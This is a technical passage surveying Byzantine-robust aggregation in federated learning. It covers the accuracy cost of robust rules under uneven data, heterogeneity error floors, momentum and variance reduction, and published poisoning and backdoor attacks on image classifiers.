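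Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same photographs without attackers. According to an unofficial summary on the website Deep Paper, accuracy on very uneven data fell from about 89% with the plain mean to about 40% with Multi-Krum at f̂ = 7, and to 10% with the trimmed mean. Mixing before the trimmed mean restored accuracy to about 86%, but only when the mixing step was set to tolerate a single hostile participant. If these figures are right, the accuracy lost to the same precaution varies a lot with the training set-up, since Chen and colleagues' trimmed mean still reached 43% at f̂ = 7.

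A server could avoid much of this cost if it could estimate f from the updates. The guarantees in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) also require the server to trim a share at least as large as the hostile share, and the paper lists adapting when that share is unknown as an open problem.

### Clipping with a threshold that adapts

Many experiments with robust rules first clip the updates, shortening any that exceed a fixed length to that length. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) proved that this clipping destroys (f, κ)-robustness. For example, suppose all honest participants send the same vector of length 10, and the server clips everything to length 2. Because the honest updates have no spread, a robust rule must return that same vector, but it receives only the shortened version. In tests, the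 best fixed threshold changed with the data, the attack and the number of attackers.

Their alternative, Adaptive Robust Clipping, derives the threshold from the updates received in each round. It shortens the k longest updates to the length of the next longest, where

k = ⌊2(f̂/n)(n − f̂)⌋,

and then applies a robust rule. With 20 participants and f̂ = 2, it shortens the three longest. This adds at most 2f̂/(n − 2f̂) to the rule's coefficient, which can at worst triple it.

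Adaptive clipping weakens the worst-case guarantee, but it helped considerably in experiments. Allouah and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 17 participants, one of them hostile, and recorded the lowest accuracy across five kinds of attack. Adaptive clipping raised this accuracy from 51.6% to 67.8% for mixing followed by a trimmed mean, and from 41.2% to 67.0% for mixing followed by the geometric median. Plain averaging without an attacker reached 76.5%. On more uneven data, clipping raised accuracy with the geometric median from 16% to 60%, compared with 70% for plain averaging without an attacker.

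The researchers attribute adaptive clipping's advantage to the start of training. With adaptive clipping, the rule's output is never longer than the longest honest gradient, which the usual rules don't guarantee. If the initial model has small gradients, attackers therefore can't move it far in the wrong direction early on. The advantage shrank as the researchers multiplied well-chosen starting weights by larger factors, and it disappeared at a factor of five.

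They also prove that a good starting point can take the error below the lower limit for arbitrary starting points, but only when the share of hostile participants is just under the largest that any algorithm can withstand. With fewer than 640 participants, this range contains at most one value of f. In one test with ten honest participants, clipping raised accuracy from about 15% to about 70% or more with one, two or three attackers, so the theorem can't account for all of the gain. These tests were also run under attack, so they don't settle whether adaptive clipping reduces the accuracy lost to robust aggregation when nobody attacks.

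### Worst cases and typical runs

When honest participants have similar data, the worst-case limit greatly overstates the error that robust aggregation adds. For ten honest thermometers with normally distributed readings, the 10% trimmed mean has 6% more squared error than the plain mean. This corresponds to an average squared difference of about 0.006 between the two, while the worst-case limit of 1/9 allows about 0.1. With 1,000 honest thermometers and f̂ = 100, the typical difference is about a hundred times smaller, but the worst-case limit is still 1/9. The difference reaches that limit only when the honest data are as lopsided as possible, with f̂ participants at one value and everyone else at another. When the values are spread symmetrically around their average, the trimmed mean removes about as much from each side.

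Some lower bounds on training error are even further from practice. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves that a known error bound, which in its simplest form is proportional to κG², is the best possible for rules with coefficient κ. Its example has two honest participants and no attacker, but the rule is constructed using the fact that both are honest, and it returns an answer as far from their average as the definition allows. The example shows that the definition alone can't guarantee a smaller error, but it doesn't show that a trimmed mean would make an error that large. Chen and colleagues' lower bound is more informative because it holds for every rule with a given f̂, although their upper bound on the same error, 90κG², is too loose to predict the result of an actual run.

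The threat can also be milder than the theory assumes. Peng and colleagues consider robust rules too conservative when participants can only mislabel data. Allouah and colleagues, who built on worst-case theory, conclude from their clipping experiments that worst-case guarantees have "limited relevance" under favourable conditions such as a good starting model.

With very uneven data, however, the 22-point loss shows that robust aggregation can greatly reduce performance without attackers in an ordinary experiment too. The theory describes these cases only roughly, because it assumes a single bound G² that holds for every possible model. In simple least-squares regression, honest gradients can differ without limit as the model moves away from the optimum, so no such bound exists. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) therefore called earlier lower bounds for uneven data "essentially vacuous"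 and proposed a bound that grows with the length of the average gradient.

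## Honest differences between participants and the error they force

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and only one of them treats a certain rare disease. Its updates contain information the other nine can't supply, so the group has the most to lose by ignoring them. But a robust aggregation rule is more likely to discard these updates than any others.

Both follow from the same quantity. If the server leaves participant i's update gᵢ out of an average of n updates, the average moves by

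‖gᵢ − ḡ‖ / (n − 1),

where ḡ is the average of all n. The further an update lies from the average, the more it changes the result, and rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean use distance from the other updates to decide what to drop. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out that an update that looks "weird" may be an attack or may contain valuable specialised data, and that the server can't tell which.

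### Failures without a hostile update

Rules that pick out a typical update can fail even when every participant is honest, because no single update may represent the whole group. Suppose 21 honest participants each send one number, and eleven send 1 while ten send −1. The mean is about 0.05, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return 1, the same value they would return without the other ten participants.

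Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit and dealt them out in blocks, so most participants saw only one or two digits. They also made each digit about half as common as the one before. With no attackers, the median's accuracy fell to about 80%. The two most common digits made up three quarters of the images, so a model could score 80% by learning only two or three digits.

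They also designed an attack called mimic, which exploits such differences by having all hostile participants copy one honest participant. No filter can single out the copies, because each is identical to an honest update. The copies do little harm when everyone has similar data, but when each participant has its own digits, they give the copied participant's digits several times their proper weight.

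Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing as a remedy. The server randomly divides the updates into groups of s, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. Averaging reduces the variance by a factor of s. But one hostile update corrupts its group's average, so the hostile share of the rule's inputs can grow by the same factor.

The table gives the accuracy in percent with and without bucketing in pairs. The runs under attack were much shorter than the others, so the two halves of the table aren't comparable.

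| Rule | Nobody hostile, sorted data | Same, with bucketing | Mimic by 5 of 25, sorted data | Same, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

No rule clearly beat the plain mean here, with or without bucketing. Mimic is a mild attack on a mean because the mean still includes every honest participant. Centred clipping came closest, probably because it shortens distant updates instead of discarding them. However, it needs a clipping length that suits the spread of the honest updates.

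*Fixing by Mixing* argues that bucketing reduces the differences only on average over the random groupings. In an unlucky round, the groups may differ as much as the original updates, and hostile participants can do the most damage in such rounds. The paper instead proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which doesn't depend on chance.

### Two cases the server cannot tell apart

A better rule can avoid some of these failures, but there is an error that no rule can avoid. Its size depends on how much honest participants differ. Let H be the set of honest participants, hᵢ the loss of participant i and h̄ the average of the honest losses. The usual model of heterogeneity assumes a bound G² such that, for every model θ,

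(1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇hᵢ(θ) − ∇h̄(θ)‖² ≤ G²,

where the sum runs over H. The left side is the variance of the honest gradients.

Suppose the ten hospitals are fitting a single parameter θ, and a hospital whose data favour the value a has the loss ½(θ − a)². Nine hospitals send updates that fit a = 0, and the tenth sends updates that fit a = 10. If the tenth is lying, the honest hospitals all agree and the right answer is 0. But the tenth may be honest, and one of the other nine may be a hostile participant pretending to have ordinary data, as in the mimic attack. Then eight honest hospitals have a = 0 and one has a = 10, so the right answer is the average of these values, 10/9, or about 1.11.

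The server receives the same ten updates in both cases, so a given rule gives the same answer in both.

| Answer | Error if the tenth is hostile | Error if the tenth is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tenth ignored) | 0 | 1.11 |
| 0.56 (halfway) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 (plain mean) | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1.11 | 1.11 | 0 |

No rule can be right in both cases, and none can guarantee an error below 0.56.

The same argument works for any numbers. Let f of the n participants send updates that fit the loss (μ/2)(θ − z)², where μ measures how sharply the loss curves, and let the rest fit (μ/2)θ². If the f unusual participants are hostile, the right answer is 0. If they are honest and f of the others are hostile, they make up a share p = f/(n − f) of the honest group, and the right answer is pz. Any answer misses one of these two by at least pz/2. In the case it misses, the squared gradient of the honest average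 loss at that answer is at least μ²p²z²/4, whereas it would be zero at the right answer.

If the unusual participants are honest, the variance of the honest gradients is

G² = p(1 − p)μ²z².

Solving this for z² and substituting gives

μ²p²z²/4 = (1/4) · p/(1 − p) · G² = (1/4) · f/(n − 2f) · G².

When the hostile share α is small, f/(n − 2f) is close to α, so the error is at least of order α·G². In the hospital example, G² is about 9.9 and the formula gives 0.31, which is the square of the unavoidable error, 0.56.

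Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound of this order on the error of every training algorithm, however long it runs. Their method's error is of the same order, so no method can improve on that order in general. Rules with a finite robustness coefficient can have an error four times larger than the lower bound, because they have to return exactly 0 in this example and can't split the error between the two cases.

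The formula doesn't depend on the number of examples per participant. Extra examples reduce the error a hostile participant can cause only if the honest participants draw their data from the same source. If their sources differ, more data only gives a more precise measurement of the difference.

### When differences grow with the gradient

*Robust Distributed Learning* uses a small example to show why least-squares regression has no fixed bound G². Two participants fit a line through the origin with slope θ, and each holds one data point. The first participant's loss is ½θ². The second's point lies directly above the origin, so its loss is ½ for every θ. Their gradients are θ and 0, so their variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit. Yet the participants do not conflict, because θ = 0 minimizes both losses.

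The paper therefore lets the permitted variance grow with the average gradient:

(1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇hᵢ(θ) − ∇h̄(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇h̄(θ)‖².

The example satisfies this with G = 0 and B = 1, because the average gradient is θ/2 and its square equals the variance.

This weaker assumption covers more problems, but it also lowers the hostile share that any algorithm can withstand. The breakdown point is no longer one half but

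1/(2 + B²).

An example with three participants shows why. Their losses are ½(θ − z)², ½θ², and zero everywhere, and one of the first two may be hostile. The best model for the honest pair is z if the second participant is hostile and 0 if the first is. The third participant is honest but provides no evidence about which answer is right. Either honest pair satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B = 1 for every z, so the server's error can be arbitrarily large even though only a third of the group is hostile.

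With four indifferent participants instead of one, B is 2 and a single hostile participant among six is enough. The proof in *Robust Distributed Learning* uses the same arrangement with losses that are nearly flat instead of completely flat. Below the breakdown point, the error floor is

(1/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

| B | Breakdown point | Floor at a hostile share of 10% | Floor at a hostile share of 15% |
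|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.03 G² | 0.05 G² |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.04 G² | 0.07 G² |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.06 G² | 0.38 G² |

Robust gradient descent comes close to these limits. If its aggregation rule has robustness coefficient κ and κB² is below 1, the error left after long training is at most κG²/(1 − κB²). The guaranteed speed of training is also multiplied by 1 − κB², and it is still unknown whether this slowdown can be avoided.

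In an experiment with ten honest participants who each held images of a single digit, four well-known rules stopped working once more than a quarter of all participants were hostile, even with nearest-neighbour mixing. A breakdown point of a quarter would correspond to B² = 2. These failures don't prove that every rule would fail there, but they were unexpected under the old limit of one half.

Large differences in data don't always do this much harm. In a least-squares problem with ten participants, three were hostile and the seven honest ones each held one distinct data point. Training still succeeded under four kinds of attack, which the fixed bound G² can't explain.

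### When one model fits everyone

The floor vanishes if G = 0. The condition above then requires every honest gradient to be zero wherever the average gradient is zero, so the best common model also suits each participant. For convex losses, *Robust Distributed Learning* shows that G² never needs to exceed twice the mean squared honest gradient at the best common model. Participants may therefore have very different data without causing a floor, as long as the same final model suits all of them.

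Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks come close to this, since they have enough parameters to fit everyone's training data at once. As training proceeds, the honest gradients all shrink, so a hostile one stands out more. They prove that the error goes to zero if B² is below 1/(60cα), where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and a hostile share of 10%, B² would have to be below 1/6, although the breakdown point alone would allow any value below 8. In their tests on digits, B² fell as they made the network wider.

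The rare disease shows the limit of this argument. Suppose nine of the ten hospitals are honest, and only one of the nine has cases of the disease. The current model suits the other eight perfectly, so their gradients are zero, while the ninth hospital's gradient is some vector g. The average is g/9, and the variance is 8‖g‖²/81, or eight times the squared length of the average. With G = 0, B² must be at least 8, so the breakdown point is at most 1/10. One hostile hospital in ten reaches that bound, so no algorithm can guarantee that the group learns about the disease, even if a single model could fit everyone's data perfectly.

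If two honest hospitals have the same kind of cases, the ratio falls from 8 to 3.5 and the breakdown point becomes 1/5.5, or about 18%, so this situation no longer rules out a guarantee against one hostile hospital in ten. The same redundancy allowed exact answers in distributed optimisation, and here a second independent source is enough to provide it. But when participants want different outputs for the same input, no single model can suit them all, and the error floor remains unless they train separate models.

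### Giving suspected updates some weight

In *Tolerating Outliers* (2024), Errami and Bergou worry that filtering may harm people with unusual data. When several hospitals train a diagnostic model together, filtering may discard updates about rare diseases, atypical symptoms or unusual responses to treatment, and the model may then recommend worse treatment for the patients affected. Minorities whose views differ sharply from the majority's may lose their influence on a shared model in the same way.

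Their method keeps every update. The server first runs an ordinary robust rule and gives full weight to the updates it accepts. An update that the rule would drop gets the weight

min(1, 1/d),

where d is its distance from the rule's output. The server then scales all the weights to add up to 1. Before that scaling, a suspected update can pull the result away from the rule's output by at most one unit, however far away it lies. This caps its influence much as Huber's estimator does, and it applies to an honest hospital with rare cases as well as to an attacker.

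Errami and Bergou tested the method on handwritten digits divided very unevenly among the participants, 20% of whom were hostile. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy, in percent, across six kinds of attack.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing | With suspected updates restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.8 | 14.0 | 70.9 | 85.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 20.0 | 52.2 | 85.0 |
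| Geometric median | 62.0 | 87.0 | 64.6 | 74.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 85.9 | 86.1 | 51.5 | 86.8 |

(The paper's summary column gives 78.1 for the restored version of the geometric median, but the accuracies it lists for the separate attacks include 74.6.)

The median and the trimmed mean gained the most, rising from barely better than guessing to 85% accuracy. Errami and Bergou suggest that when a rule fails, its output contains hostile updates and the updates it dropped include many honest ones, so restoring them helps. Each figure is the best accuracy reached at any point in a run, so it overstates the final accuracy of runs that later deteriorated.

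Although the method improves on the original rule, its proven error bound is weaker. The bound has twice the original coefficient and an added constant that stays above zero even when all honest updates are identical. Giving suspected updates less weight reduces the constant, but it also reduces the influence of honest participants with unusual data.

The tests also don't show whether minorities benefit, because Errami and Bergou report only overall accuracy, which hardly changes if a model gets better or worse at something rare. Karimireddy and colleagues' experiment with rare digits is better evidence that filtering harms unusual data, though that result is also based on overall accuracy, not accuracy on each digit.

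### Attacks that use the spread of honest data

Differences between honest participants also let attackers send larger errors without standing out. An attack called ALIE ("a little is enough") estimates the average and standard deviation of the honest gradients in each coordinate and sends the average minus a small multiple of the standard deviation. Karimireddy and colleagues used a multiple of about 0.25. If the honest values have a standard deviation of 1, the false value is 0.25 below the average. If uneven data raise the standard deviation to 4, the false value can be 1.0 below the average and look no more unusual than before.

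*Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* recalibrated ALIE and another simple attack, IPM, for this larger spread. IPM sends a vector pointing against the honest average. Both attacks had been designed for participants with similar data. Recalibration made them significantly more effective, and they often did more damage than Min-Max and Min-Sum, which are designed for uneven data but take more computation or need access to other participants' gradients.

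In Errami and Bergou's tests, Min-Max reduced the median's accuracy to 14.9% and Min-Sum to 12.8%, while ALIE left it at 27.3% and IPM at 54.2%. If those versions of ALIE and IPM weren't calibrated for uneven data, the worst-case accuracies in the table above are probably too high, especially for the rules that seemed robust. Defences may look adequate against a standard list of attacks because the attacks weren't adjusted to the data.

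### When the plain mean does better

Peng and colleagues defend the plain mean for cases where attackers can only mislabel data and honest participants differ strongly. If a share α of the participants is poisoned and mislabelling can move a gradient at most a distance A from the honest average, the mean of all the gradients is at most αA from that average.

Peng and colleagues explain why A is limited for a simple image classifier. For each class, the gradient for one image is the image's pixel values multiplied by the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. A false label changes these multipliers but not the image, and every multiplier stays between −1 and 1, so a poisoned gradient has the same limit on its length as an honest one.

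Let ξ be the largest distance between any honest participant's gradient and the honest average. If each honest participant holds one class that nobody else has, ξ is about as large as A. A poisoned gradient is then no further from the average than some honest ones, so a filter may drop an honest gradient that no other participant can replace. For example, suppose only one participant has images of 7s. In the coordinates that matter for recognising a 7, that participant's gradient has one sign, while the others' gradients are small and have the opposite sign. A trimmed mean discards the only update that would teach the model to recognise a 7, whereas the plain mean keeps it but also includes poisoned gradients of limited size.

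In the theory, the squared error that remains after long training is of order α²A² for the mean. Peng and colleagues bound it at order α²ξ²/(1 − 2α)² for the trimmed mean and αξ² for centred clipping. When A and ξ are about equal, the trimmed mean's bound is 1.6 times the mean's at a poisoned share of 10% and 25 times at 40%, ignoring constants. These upper bounds alone don't prove that the trimmed mean does worse. But no algorithm that treats participants alike can get below the order of α²ξ² in this situation, and the mean achieves that order at any poisoned share.

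This floor has α² where the earlier one had α because ξ measures the most unusual participant, while G² averages over all of them. In the hospital example, ξ² is about 79 and G² is about 9.9, so α²ξ² is about 0.8 and α·G² is about 1.0.

The experiments had nine honest participants and one that either relabeled each digit y as 9 − y or chose the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. When all participants had similar data, the mean did clearly worse than the robust rules with a simple classifier, but about as well as most of them with neural networks. When each participant held a single class, every method lost accuracy, but the mean lost the least, and the trimmed mean failed altogether with neural networks.

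Peng and colleagues also varied how unevenly they distributed the digits and how often the poisoned participant changed a label. On the most uneven split, the mean beat every robust rule, even when all the poisoned participant's labels were false. On a slightly more even split, it beat them only when at most 80% of those labels were false. The researchers recommend the mean when participants' data differ enough or when the poisoning has no more effect than the honest differences between participants.

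A server can follow this advice only if it knows that the participants compute their gradients from data. The limit A doesn't apply to arbitrary vectors, and the plain mean has no defence against them. The server would also need some idea of how much the honest participants' data differ, although it sees only updates, some of which may be false.

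## Noise, memory and influence over many rounds

The robustness coefficient limits how far hostile participants can move the result in one round. Training takes thousands of rounds, and the final model can still be bad even if the limit holds in every round. This can happen even when all honest participants draw from the same data, because their gradients still differ. To save time, a participant usually computes each gradient on a small random sample of its examples, called a batch, which adds sampling noise.

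### Small pushes that add up

Suppose the honest gradients for a single weight of the model have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fifth of the participants are hostile. The hostile participants can shift the median by at most about 0.32, according to the earlier equation for its bias. This is only about a third of the typical error in a single honest gradient, but it exceeds the mean, so the median may fall to about −0.22 and move the model the wrong way.

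The same shift can occur in every round. With 25 participants, the median's random error in one round is about 0.28, so the noise hides the shift at first. Over time, however, random errors partly cancel, while shifts in a constant direction accumulate. If the honest gradient barely changes during 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 32 times the step size and the random errors to only about 3 times. The drift stops where the honest gradient has grown to 0.32 and cancels the shift. If the loss curves only gently, that point can be far from the minimum.

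*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can do serious damage with updates well within the spread of honest ones. Researchers had generally assumed that harm required large changes. In this attack, which the previous section called ALIE, the hostile participants don't need to see anyone else's updates. When everyone draws from the same data, they can estimate the spread from their own.

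In one test on the CIFAR-10 photographs, a fifth of the participants shifted every weight by one standard deviation. About 16% of normally distributed honest values lie at least that far out on the same side. The attack cut accuracy from 59.6% to roughly 43% when the server used the plain mean, 33% with a trimmed mean and 20% with Krum. Krum did worst because it returns a single update and picked a hostile one. The plain mean did best because it averages hostile updates with honest ones, so a fifth of the participants, each one standard deviation off, move it by only 0.2 standard deviations. A server still can't rely on the plain mean, because one very large vector would ruin it.

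### When the noise exceeds the gradient

A step reduces the loss only if it points roughly the right way, and limiting its distance from the honest mean doesn't guarantee that. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives a small example. Three honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two hostile participants send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is within the honest range and only 0.2 from the honest mean but has the wrong sign.

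An error of 0.2 would hardly matter early in training, when the gradient might be 10. Near a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise remains, so the same error can reverse the step. Xie and colleagues proved that this can happen with the median when honest participants have a majority of one. With 12 hostile participants out of 25, the expected median can have the wrong sign whenever the true gradient is smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations. Their experiments used nearly the largest hostile share that the rules allow, so the results show how badly training can go, not how it typically goes. Xie and colleagues don't dispute the earlier theorems, but they argue that bounding the error is not enough to secure training.

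Some of those theorems already assumed a limit on noise. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) states that the standard deviation of the honest gradients must stay below a certain multiple of the true gradient's length. The multiple depends on the rule, and according to *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, the requirement gets stricter as the number of hostile participants rises. When the gradient's length halves, a participant needs four times as many examples per batch to keep the same ratio of noise to gradient length. If the noise doesn't vanish near the minimum, every fixed batch size eventually violates the condition. Training may still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

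### Why a rule must remember who sent what

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a whole class of methods cannot avoid this kind of error. The class contains every algorithm whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the participants' names separately in each round. For any such algorithm and a large enough group, there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order

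ασ²/μ,

where α is the hostile share, σ² the variance of one participant's gradient and μ the curvature of the loss. More rounds don't help, and the error grows as the loss gets flatter.

The proof constructs two problems that look the same to the server. Suppose 1,000 participants train a single parameter x.

In the first problem, everyone is honest. A participant's gradient is usually x, but 1% of the time the participant draws a rare example and the gradient is x − 10. The average gradient is x − 0.1, so the best model is x = 0.1.

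In the second problem, every honest gradient is exactly x, so the best model is 0. Sixty participants are hostile, and in each round about ten of them send x − 10, matching the number of rare examples in a round of the first problem. The server receives about 990 copies of x and ten of x − 10 in both problems, so any answer it gives is off by at least 0.05 in one of them.

The same ambiguity about rare, extreme values that limited pooling earlier recurs here in every round. In the earlier bound, the squared error fell as the number of examples per participant grew. An algorithm that ignores which participant sent each update gets that benefit only from the examples in a single batch, however many batches each participant processes.

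The server can tell the two problems apart by tracking which participant sent each gradient. Over 1,000 rounds of the first problem, each participant sends the rare value about ten times. In the second, sixty participants send it about 167 times each and the other 940 never do. If the server averages each participant's gradients over all rounds and then takes the median of those averages, it gets about x − 0.1 in the first problem and exactly x in the second.

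The theorem also applies to a server that smooths its own output over time, or uses the previous result as the reference point for centred clipping, because such a server remembers past results but still ignores who sent each update. In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests without momentum, all the robust rules, including centred clipping, lost considerable accuracy under ALIE. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that every method without memory fails on every problem.

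Memory helps only if the hostile participants stay the same. If different participants can be hostile in each round, the lower bound applies to all algorithms. A participant who can rejoin under a new name has the same advantage, which is why Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering everyone before training. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) also points out that after a hostile participant becomes honest, its earlier misbehaviour can still affect its contributions for as long as the memory lasts. The paper therefore uses a method whose expected memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

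### Averaging each participant's gradients over time

Averaging over all past rounds isn't practical during training, because the model and its gradient keep changing. Karimireddy and colleagues instead have each participant send a running average called momentum:

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁.

Here gₜ is the participant's new gradient, mₜ₋₁ is the average it sent in the previous round, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The server applies a robust rule to these averages instead of the raw gradients.

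As with pooled readings, averaging k independent gradients divides their standard deviation by √k. Momentum gives the gradient from j rounds ago a weight of (1 − β)βʲ. Adding up the squares of these weights shows that momentum eventually reduces the variance by a factor of (1 − β)/(1 + β), as much as a plain average of

k = (1 + β)/(1 − β)

gradients. A constant push doesn't shrink, because the average of a constant is the same constant. A hostile participant can of course send any vector in place of its momentum, but that vector now has to compete with honest vectors that lie much closer together.

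The table continues the example in which the honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 and a fifth of the participants are hostile.

| β | Equivalent number of gradients k | Honest standard deviation | Size of a constant push of 1, in honest standard deviations | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
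| 0.99 | 199 | 0.07 | 14.1 | 0.02 |

Without momentum, a push of 1 does not stand out from the honest values, but at β = 0.99 it is far outside their range. When β is 0.9 or higher, the largest possible shift of the median is smaller than the honest gradient of 0.1, so the model moves in the right direction.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient falls roughly as

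σ · √((1/n + α)/T),

where T is the number of rounds. There is no error floor, so given enough rounds the gradient becomes as small as desired. The cost of resistance is extra time. To reach a given accuracy, T has to be proportional to 1/n + α. With 100 participants, this is 0.01 if everyone is honest and 0.11 if ten are hostile, compared with 1 for a participant training alone. The attack makes training 11 times slower, but it is still about nine times faster than working alone. These are the same proportions as in the earlier bound for pooling data with limited variance.

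That comparison ignores the proof's constants, which are very large. For centred clipping, α is multiplied by 4,000, and the proof holds only if no more than about 10% of participants are hostile. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) covers any hostile minority and several common rules, but its bound for the median, the geometric median and a variant of Krum gets worse as more participants join. The theory proves that momentum removes the error floor, but it doesn't prove that a group of realistic size gains from collaborating.

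The experiments are more encouraging. Farhadkhani and colleagues trained image classifiers under four kinds of attack, with 15 participants for handwritten digits and 25 for CIFAR-10. In the runs they highlight, five participants were hostile. At β = 0.99, the robust rules covered by their theory reached about the same accuracy as plain averaging without an attack. Without momentum (β = 0), ALIE could do considerable damage. Momentum was not enough for every rule, since one outside their theory did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without it. At β = 0.99, centred clipping resisted ALIE well but did much worse against false labels.

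Attackers have also adapted to momentum. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an existing attack in which the attacker uses the honest participants' momentum to choose which updates to send.

### What it costs to reduce noise

Momentum averages the current gradient with gradients that participants computed for earlier versions of the model. At β = 0.99, the gradients in this average have a mean age of 99 rounds. In their proof, Farhadkhani and colleagues show separately that a higher β brings the honest participants' averages closer together and that it moves those averages further from the current gradient. The model therefore has to change slowly, and their theorem requires the step size to shrink roughly in proportion to 1 − β. Participants also have to take part regularly, because a phone that joins for a single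 round has no earlier gradients to average.

Larger batches reduce noise without relying on old gradients. The same square-root rule applies to a batch of b examples, so a hundred examples reduce the noise to a tenth. This works even if the server doesn't know who sent what, but each participant does b times as much computation per round. The lower bound for methods without memory is proportional to the variance, so a larger batch reduces that error but doesn't remove it. Karimireddy and colleagues note that some noise probably remains even if a participant uses all its examples in every round, because training programs often alter the examples at random.

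A third approach is variance reduction. In a typical version, each participant occasionally computes a gradient on all its data. Between these full passes, it measures how the gradient of a small batch has changed since the last step and adds that change to the previous estimate. It computes the old and new gradients on the same examples, so much of their noise cancels. This takes extra computation for the occasional full pass and for a second gradient on each example in the other rounds.

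*Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) compares how many rounds momentum and variance reduction need. To halve the length of the remaining gradient, momentum may need 16 times as many rounds once noise dominates, while variance reduction needs four times as many. If 100 participants each hold 10,000 examples and use batches of 100, and we set the constants to 1, variance reduction is about four times slower when 10% of them are hostile than when all are honest.

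However, their method has a higher error floor when participants' data differ. In their comparison, its floor on the squared gradient is m/b times momentum's, where m is the number of examples each participant holds, which is a factor of 100 in the example. These are proven bounds, and the actual difference may be smaller, but removing noise faster doesn't necessarily make a method safer when honest participants disagree.

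### Differences that averaging leaves in place

All these methods reduce only the part of the variation that changes from round to round. Suppose honest participants' long-run average gradients differ with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the noise in a single round still has a standard deviation of 1. After averaging k gradients, the total standard deviation is

√(0.3² + 1/k).

This is 1.04 without averaging, 0.38 for k = 19 and 0.31 for k = 199. It never falls below 0.3, so a hostile participant can push by 0.3 in every round and look like an honest participant with slightly unusual data. Averaging therefore doesn't remove the heterogeneity floor described in the previous section.

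Some differences between participants persist even if all their data come from the same source. The theorems about momentum assume that participants draw new, independent examples in every round. If each participant reuses the same 100 examples, its long-run average in this illustration stays about 0.1 away from the true average, however long training lasts.

Recent work still relies on momentum. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) combines participants' momentum and robust aggregation with Muon, an optimiser that has done well on large language models. In tests on image classifiers and a language model with 38 million parameters, the method usually resisted attacks better than simpler optimisers. As with earlier methods, its error bound includes a term for heterogeneity that more training does not remove.

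### Changes aimed at a few inputs

A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer to particular inputs, such as a single photograph or any image with a certain mark.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already planted backdoors in federated learning in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). Baruch and colleagues say that attack needed only a few hostile participants but relied on honest participants having different data. They showed that backdoors also work when everyone draws from the same data. In their tests, 12 of 51 participants were hostile and kept each weight within a fifth of a standard deviation of the average. The table shows the model's accuracy on ordinary images and the percentage of marked images that it gave the attacker's label.

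| Rule | CIFAR-10, ordinary images | CIFAR-10, marked images | Digits, ordinary images | Digits, marked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.6 | – | 96.1 | – |
| Plain mean | 59.1 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 36.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Krum | 52.5 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 100 |

On the digits, every marked image got the wrong label, but a server that watched only overall accuracy would have seen it fall by less than one percentage point. The plain mean did better here because it diluted the attack, but with larger changes the model it produced also mislabelled every marked digit, while still labelling 95.6% of ordinary digits correctly.

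The guarantees in this section concern the average loss, so they don't rule out such a result. Misclassifying one image in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. If the mark never appears in the honest data, the average loss doesn't measure how the model responds to it. Models with and without a backdoor can then have the same small average gradient.

In the earlier example, the drift stopped once the honest gradient was large enough to cancel the push. But a backdoor can change the model in directions that hardly affect honest participants' losses, so their gradients do little to reverse it. Momentum limits the size of each push, but small pushes can still add up if nothing opposes them.

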